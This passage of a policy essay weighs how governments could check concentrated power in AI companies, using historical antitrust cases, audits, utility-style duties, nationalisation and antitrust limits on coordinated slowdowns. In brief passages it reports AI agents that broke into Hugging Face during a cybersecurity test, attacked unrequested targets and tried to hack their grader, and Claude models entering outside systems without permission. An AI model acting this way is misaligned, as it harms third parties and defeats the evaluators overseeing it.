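| East India Company | 1767 | The company ran out of money | Regulation in 1773, Crown rule in 1858 | 6 and 91 |
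| Standard Oil | 1879 | Journalism and a willing president | Breakup in 1911 | 32 |
| AT&T | 1930 | Complaints that it shut out other manufacturers | Free patents in 1956, breakup in 1984 | 26 and 54 |
| IBM | 1956 | Rivals' complaints | Case dropped in 1982 | 26 |
| Instagram | 2012 | Public anger at technology companies | Government lost in 2025, appeal pending | 13 |
| Large banks | 1984 | The crash of 2008 | New category of supervision in 2010 | 26 |

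Governments acted after a financial crisis in only two of the six cases. In the other four, complaints and politics were enough to make them act. Ignorance explains less of the delay than one might expect. Officials knew for decades about Standard Oil's discounts and the danger of large bank failures, but they lacked suitable laws, lost in court, or did not want to act. Better information about AI companies would not remove those obstacles.

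Some interventions that came late for one market came early for another. By 1956, it was too late for free use of AT&T's patents to open up the telephone business, but the semiconductor industry was just beginning. In 1969, IBM already dominated computers, but the independent software industry was still small. In both cases, the clearest benefits came in markets that the company did not yet control.

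In the main example of the earlier calculation, waiting made sense only if late action would succeed more than 83% of the time. On a generous count, four of the six cases (the East India Company, Standard Oil, AT&T and the banks) were successes, or 67%. Someone who thinks 86 years is too long, or that a category with no firms in it is a failure, would count fewer.

Six cases are far too few to settle the matter, and these six aren't a random sample. Even if late action worked 83% of the time, a random sample of six would contain four or fewer successes about 27% of the time.

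### The cases nobody remembers

People remember these companies because governments fought them, so selection bias makes the list a poor guide to what usually happens. Suppose 100 companies become powerful enough to worry officials. Sixty lose their power to new rivals within ten years, 30 stay powerful and nobody acts, and the government takes on the other ten and wins seven times. A history of those ten fights would put the government's success rate at 70%, but it would leave out the 60 companies for which waiting worked and the 30 for which it didn't.

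MySpace once led social networking and declined without court intervention. Histories of private power rarely include such companies, so the six cases probably make government action look more necessary than it usually is.

Other omissions bias the record the opposite way. A company that completely captured its regulator might never have been sued, leaving historians no court record to study. Successful early action also leaves little trace. If the FTC had blocked Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012, Instagram might have failed as an independent company, and few people would now credit the FTC with foresight.

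The six cases also come only from Britain and the United States, whose governments were strong enough to overrule their own companies. They don't show what happens when a government is too weak to control a company, as the rulers of Bengal were with the East India Company.

Historians also can't observe what would have happened without the government's action. IBM lost ground while it was on trial, but smaller and cheaper computers were coming onto the market at the same time. Only the AT&T study has a comparison group, so the other cases are better for showing how intervention can succeed or fail than for measuring how often it does.

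### Speed and military value

AI moves much faster than any of these industries did. The Standard Oil and Instagram cases each took about five years, whereas in 2026 OpenAI fell behind Anthropic and recovered within months. A judge who ruled on an AI company five years after a complaint would probably be looking at a different market. A long lawsuit could therefore do less about AI than the historical cases suggest. The IBM case is more encouraging, because the company decided to sell its software separately before the government filed suit.

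A government is also likely to hesitate to act against a company that it needs for defense and cannot replace, even when its own antitrust lawyers want to act. AT&T's importance to defense helped it avoid a breakup in 1956, and the Pentagon tried to protect it again in 1981. In 2026, however, the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, a supplier whose model, Claude, it had praised. This may be because the Pentagon could replace Claude with other companies' models, whereas there was only one national telephone network.

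## Which signs and measures could governments use before a catastrophe?

Officials knew about Standard Oil's secret discounts decades before a court broke the company up. Noticing private power early therefore helps little unless a government has also decided how to respond. For AI companies, it could decide in advance which facts to measure and what response each would justify. Most of these facts are already recorded somewhere.

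Congress could obtain some of this information without passing a law, because a committee can subpoena records on its own. A new statute would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chip sales and the industry's ties to the White House.

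### Early signs, and who holds the data

A growing gap between a developer's internal models and the ones it sells would suggest that it is gaining abilities nobody else has. Officials could give both models the same tests, or count the days between a model's first use inside the company and its first sale. Only the developer and any evaluators it lets in have these data. The developer could make the gap look smaller by offering the model at a price nobody would pay. A large gap can also come from longer testing, so a developer that tests a model for six months before release will look worse than one that tests for a week.

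Shares of computing power indicate who could train the next frontier model. Chip makers, cloud companies and electricity utilities each hold part of the data, but a developer could hide its true share by renting chips through affiliates. The totals can also mislead, because they include chips used to serve customers as well as those used for research. If two companies each control 20% of the world's AI chips, but one uses a tenth of its chips for research and the other uses half, the second has five times as much computing power for research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting auditors see how a developer divides its computing power between such uses.

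A government can measure its dependence on a supplier by dividing the cost of leaving by the annual price of the contract. The benefits agency in the earlier example would pay $20 million to leave a $5 million-a-year contract, a ratio of four. A high ratio may reflect the agency's old software more than anything the supplier did. Agencies hold both figures, but an official who likes the supplier can exaggerate the cost of leaving, and one who fears criticism can name a second supplier that couldn't do the work. A practice switch, in which the agency runs a real task on a rival's model for a week, would be harder to fake.

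Governments could estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing two separate counts, as biologists do to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, independent monitors find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The developers reported 12 of the monitors' 30, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100, and developers didn't report 60 of them. This estimate is too low if both groups tend to notice the same conspicuous incidents.

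Developers hold the logs of what their models did, while security firms and the owners of affected systems hold other evidence. A company could keep its incident count low by logging less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission during testing. A company that discloses more cases than its rivals may have less safe models, or it may just be searching for cases more thoroughly.

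Important decisions that no outside body can review are the most direct sign of unaccountable power. Andy Konwinski's essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently make some answers worse when users seemed to be training competing models. Researchers protested and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski objects more to the company's belief that "the decision was theirs to make" than to the policy itself.

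A government could list the company decisions that affect many outsiders, such as who gets a restricted model first, and check whether anyone outside the company can obtain the reasons and change the result. The evidence is in board minutes, contracts and usage policies. A company could appear to pass this test by setting up an appeals panel that it appoints and can ignore. Counting unreviewed decisions would reveal little, because every business makes thousands of them.

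### Audits

Disclosure is the mildest measure, but developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, and outsiders may not understand the rest. Brundage and colleagues would instead give independent auditors access to confidential records, training processes and staff, and let them publish their conclusions. Financial auditors review a company's accounts in much the same way. The audits would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and the findings would expire when the facts behind them changed.

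Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more access and examine the whole organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. To be sure that a chief executive had not given a model a hidden loyalty, a government would probably need level 4.

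These audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, poor security and social harms such as addiction to AI, but not the company's own power. Legislators could add that with a small change, by requiring auditors to record who uses an internal model and for what.

Audits appeal to people who otherwise disagree about AI regulation. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists among its contributors Dean Ball, who favours waiting before regulating AI, and Stephen Casper, who criticises calls to wait. Not every contributor endorses every claim in the paper.

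The main objection to audits is that a company can choose a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and make people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee accounting firms.

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a closer form of inspection. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer with access like an employee's, check whether it kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and had begun working with such evaluators by November. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

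Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. That seems right, and Amodei has since moved towards this view. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation on audits and embedded evaluators. Until Congress passes it, evaluators who find something alarming must rely on the company to act on it.

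### Cotra's two proposals

Cotra, who fears that one company's AI could outmatch a state's defences, would require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. Rivals and governments would then get the same model, and outsiders could test it.

One objection to a rule like this is that some models are dangerous. The rule would have forced Anthropic either to sell Mythos to criminals or to stop using it to find flaws. Regulators could soften it by giving developers time to test a model and then letting them sell a dangerous one only to vetted buyers, such as hospitals, security agencies and competitors. But whoever vetted the buyers would also become powerful.

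Buyers of a model also don't get the seller's chips. If a developer can run a million copies and its largest customer can afford to run ten thousand, the developer has a hundred times as much AI labour. The rule would therefore do more to reveal what a model can do than to make companies equal.

Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls against secret retraining. For example, a model trained this way should refuse to help the company's chief executive spy on a regulator. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar aim, but the company can rewrite it. Under Cotra's proposal, a third party would check that companies met both requirements.

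Obedience to the law is hard to define. Two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, so a model deciding whether Hegseth's orders were lawful would have had no settled answer. Laws also differ between countries, and a dictator can change them. A narrower rule would have models refuse only clearly illegal orders and leave disputed cases to people. Models would then still refuse some of the worst orders, such as a secret order to sabotage an investigation, but the rule would do nothing about Larkfield, which breaks no law.

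### Limits on deals and duties to customers

Competition authorities could stop cloud companies from buying larger stakes in AI developers, ban exclusive supply agreements, and restrict what an investor learns about a rival's plans. Lina Khan's warnings about lock-in and Wheeler's fear of takeovers after a crash support such rules.

The main objection is that developers need the money. An authority can partly address this by allowing an investment but forbidding its conditions. For example, Amazon could have invested in Anthropic without requiring Anthropic to spend the same sum on Amazon's cloud, though Amazon might then have invested less.

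Utility-style duties would deal with dependence more directly. A legislature could require suppliers of essential AI services to treat similar customers alike, give notice before withdrawing a model, and return customers' records in a usable format. Businesses that build on these models would benefit most, because they fear the provider will favour its own products. A duty to treat customers alike might have stopped Anthropic from secretly giving worse answers to suspected competitors.

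Critics of utility regulation can point to AT&T, which stayed dominant for decades under regulation. Regulators that guarantee a company's place in the market may protect it from newcomers. Legislators could reduce this risk by regulating how an AI supplier treats hospitals and ministries, without giving it an exclusive territory or a guaranteed profit. The supplier should also be free to refuse a dangerous customer, as long as the customer can appeal.

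### A research commons

A government could also help people outside the companies do advanced research. Konwinski proposes a commons in which universities, companies and public bodies share chips, state-of-the-art models and staff, with public and charitable funding. Researchers could then study the most capable systems without joining one of a few private companies.

Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest developers, but he hopes scarcity would push researchers towards ideas the companies overlook. DeepSeek's efficient methods give this some support. But a commons with $2 billion a year would have less than half the $5 billion that Amodei once predicted a single training run would cost. It would probably help more by training people who can check the companies' claims than by building a rival model.

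Konwinski's main precedent is the internet, whose open protocols anyone can build on. But a few companies, including Google and Meta, came to dominate services that run on those protocols. A commons might likewise produce excellent public research that mainly benefits whoever owns the most chips.

A commons could also spread dangerous knowledge. Its managers could restrict access to some models and experiments, as laboratories do with dangerous viruses, though each restriction would make the commons slightly less open.

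### Public shares, joint programmes and nationalisation

If the public owned part of an AI company, the public would receive some of the profits from automation. Altman, for example, has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, which would be worth $62.5 billion at the company's November valuation of $1.25 trillion. But the stake would give the government little control.

A government can ask for more control over a company. In 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel without a seat on the board. The same year, it obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI company could let a government veto a change of control or the secret retraining of a model. Owning shares might tempt a government to regulate the company less strictly, so a fund independent of the officials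 who write the rules could hold them.

In a public–private programme, the government would pay for the most advanced work and set its security rules, while companies supplied the models and staff. America's nuclear weapons laboratories, which contractors run for the Energy Department, are somewhat similar. Amodei prefers some form of joint governance, which is broadly consistent with this approach. A joint programme could give the government expertise it lacks, but it might also create a dangerous alliance between a president and a leading developer. Including several developers and giving members of both parties in Congress full access would make a secret deal harder.

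Nationalisation is the most severe measure. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't control it. The comparison has some merit because governments don't let private companies own nuclear weapons, but most people use AI for ordinary work such as writing emails, and nuclear weapons have no comparable everyday use.

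A US president would need Congress to authorise the nationalisation of an AI company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay the owners fair compensation. Anthropic and OpenAI together would cost about $2.65 trillion at the valuations they sought in November. Many of their best researchers might also leave. The government could reduce the cost by taking only the most dangerous models or data centres, but it would still control AI more capable than anything its citizens could buy.

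### The race, and the fight over an antitrust exemption

Several of these measures would keep rival companies at a similar level. Cotra acknowledges that this conflicts with preventing AI systems from escaping human control, because developers in a tighter race have less time to make their models safe. For example, a developer with a six-month lead can finish a thorough three-month safety review and still release first. If a new rule cuts that lead to one month, a rival will be able to release before the same review is finished.

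Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. The numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for one developer, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes care | 3 | 1 |
| Developer hurries | 4 | 2 |

Hurrying earns the developer one more point than taking care, whatever the rival does. Both therefore hurry and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both took care. An agreement to take care would help only if each could check that the other was keeping it. A penalty for hurrying would also work if it took away more than one point, because taking care would then be the better choice in both columns.

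In summer 2026, OpenAI agents trying to score well on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. OpenAI paused its training, and Altman said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development". By mid-September, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said development should slow down.

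If AI companies agreed to slow down, they might break the law. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. But courts usually rule against agreements to limit output without considering any justification, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety as one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public.

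Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop work on it and notify other developers, who would pause work on similar models until the problem is solved. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, more if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who can trigger a pause, and most if they sign a formal agreement with one another. The commitments and checks that would make a pause work are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

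Some of the companies therefore wanted an exemption from antitrust law. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed the narrowest version. Their July bill would let AI developers share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Senators also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

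The broad version met opposition from people who rarely agree. The Trump administration dismissed it as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few companies from one country would write the rules for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez competes with those companies, but that doesn't make his objection less valid.

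On 21 September, before any exemption for coordination had been granted, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a lawsuit claiming that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paying subscribers. Eight days later, companies including all four signed the White House accord, in which, as Mascellino notes, they agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

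AI companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their joint safety work. Altman said that OpenAI could address safety without waiting for one. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. One recalled that industries had often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition. The Chamber doesn't name the experts or say how many took part, so this is a collection of informed opinions rather than a poll.

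Antitrust law should treat sharing a warning about a newly discovered attack differently from agreeing on how fast to build the next model. Warnings help customers and do little to restrict competition, so an exemption or clear guidance for them would have few drawbacks. An agreement on speed would let the most powerful companies decide how much competition they face. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at defined danger thresholds, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors. Amodei's November principles include legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, which would also leave the decision to Congress.

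A legal speed limit would also affect who holds power, because a lead gives a company less of an advantage when research is slower. Smaller companies could keep catching up if the limit applied only at the frontier, but the leaders would stay ahead if it applied equally to everyone, and Gomez's objection would then apply to the statute as well.

### Moving power to the state

If the government had nationalised Anthropic in early 2026, the officials who threatened the company over its usage limits would have decided what Claude refused to do. They could have removed the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without negotiating with anyone.

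Supporters of public control can reply that voters can replace a government. In November 2026, voters gave the opposition both chambers of Congress. Anthropic's customers and outside shareholders have less power than that over its founders. But the president still runs the agencies that would operate a nationalised model. If the model also did work that officials might refuse to do, an election would be a weaker check than it is today.

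Milder measures also move power, so it is worth asking who gains it and who could overrule them.

| Measure | Who gains power | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Auditors and whoever licenses them | Courts, if companies can appeal |
| Selling internal models | Buyers, and officials who grant exceptions | Courts and legislators |
| Models that obey the law | Legislators and judges | Voters and higher courts |
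| Limits on deals | Competition authorities | Courts |
| Utility-style duties | A regulatory commission | Courts and legislators |
| Research commons | Whoever allocates the chips | Funders and an independent board |
| Golden share | The official who holds the veto | Courts, within narrow limits |
| Public–private programme | The president and the chosen companies | Congress, if it can see secret work |
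| Nationalisation | Whoever directs the agency | Congress and courts |

The checks get weaker towards the bottom of the table, mainly because officials can classify the work. Audits can also shift power to the state if political appointees choose the auditors. The White House task force already oversees the companies' voluntary audits, and one of its vice chairs negotiated against Anthropic for the Pentagon. A president would find it harder to use an agency against a critic if its members served fixed terms and came from both parties.

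Legislators can also limit officials' discretion by writing numerical thresholds into the law. An official can't single out a hostile company if every supplier above a threshold has the same duty. But companies can game fixed thresholds, and the thresholds go out of date. A sensible compromise is to let officials start mild measures when a company crosses a threshold, but require a court's approval for severe ones, so that judges look most closely at the decisions where a mistake or a grudge would do the most damage.

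Cotra's proposal for law-abiding models is unusual because it could restrain both governments and companies. A model that refused clearly illegal orders would refuse them from a president as well as a chief executive. But a leader who controls the legislature can legalize the order first.

### An example of a graduated response

Suppose a government wants to respond to Larkfield, and an independent agency checks three signs every six months and pairs each with a measure. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a real government would have to test them on past data.

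| Sign and threshold | Measure | Evidence for a stronger response | Evidence for a weaker one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield has used a model for over six months that beats anything outsiders can buy | Auditors with a legal right of access | The gap grows between two readings, or auditors find secret changes to the model | A rival sells an equal model, or auditors confirm that a safety problem explains the delay |
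| Essential customers would need over 12 months to leave | Duties to give notice, return records and keep serving customers while they switch | A practice switch fails, or customers accept worse terms because they can't leave | A large customer changes supplier without serious disruption |
| Larkfield controls over 25% of the computing power used for AI research | A temporary ban on buying rivals and signing exclusive supply deals | Cloud companies turn rivals away for lack of chips | New suppliers open, or rivals match Larkfield's models with far fewer chips |

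At the first reading, Larkfield's private model has been ahead for eight months, its hospital customers would need 14 months to leave, and it has 12% of the research computing power. The agency therefore sends in auditors and imposes the duties to customers, but does not intervene in Larkfield's deals. No official has to prove that the company did anything wrong or that a disaster is coming.

Six months later, a hospital group has moved to a rival, which took five months. The agency drops the duties for hospitals but keeps them for the army, which failed its own practice switch. The auditors report that the private model's lead has grown to 14 months and that Larkfield uses the model to plan its negotiations with ministries. The agency asks a court to make Larkfield offer the model to vetted buyers, including Larkfield's rivals. Larkfield argues that the model is too dangerous to sell. The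 judge gives the company 90 days to test safeguards. After that, it must offer the model to those buyers or use it only for safety research.

Larkfield would have reasons to cheat. It could split its best model into several specialised ones, each slightly below the threshold, or persuade a friendly hospital to stage an easy switch. Auditors could test the models together, and the agency could choose which hospital takes part. Even without cheating, Larkfield's lead could look larger than it is if a rival kept an equally good model secret, so each measure would expire after a year unless a new reading supported it.

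None of the three signs would justify nationalising Larkfield. To do so, the government should have to show Congress and a court that the company had defied lawful orders, that no other supplier could replace it, and that taking control of a particular model or data centre would not be enough.
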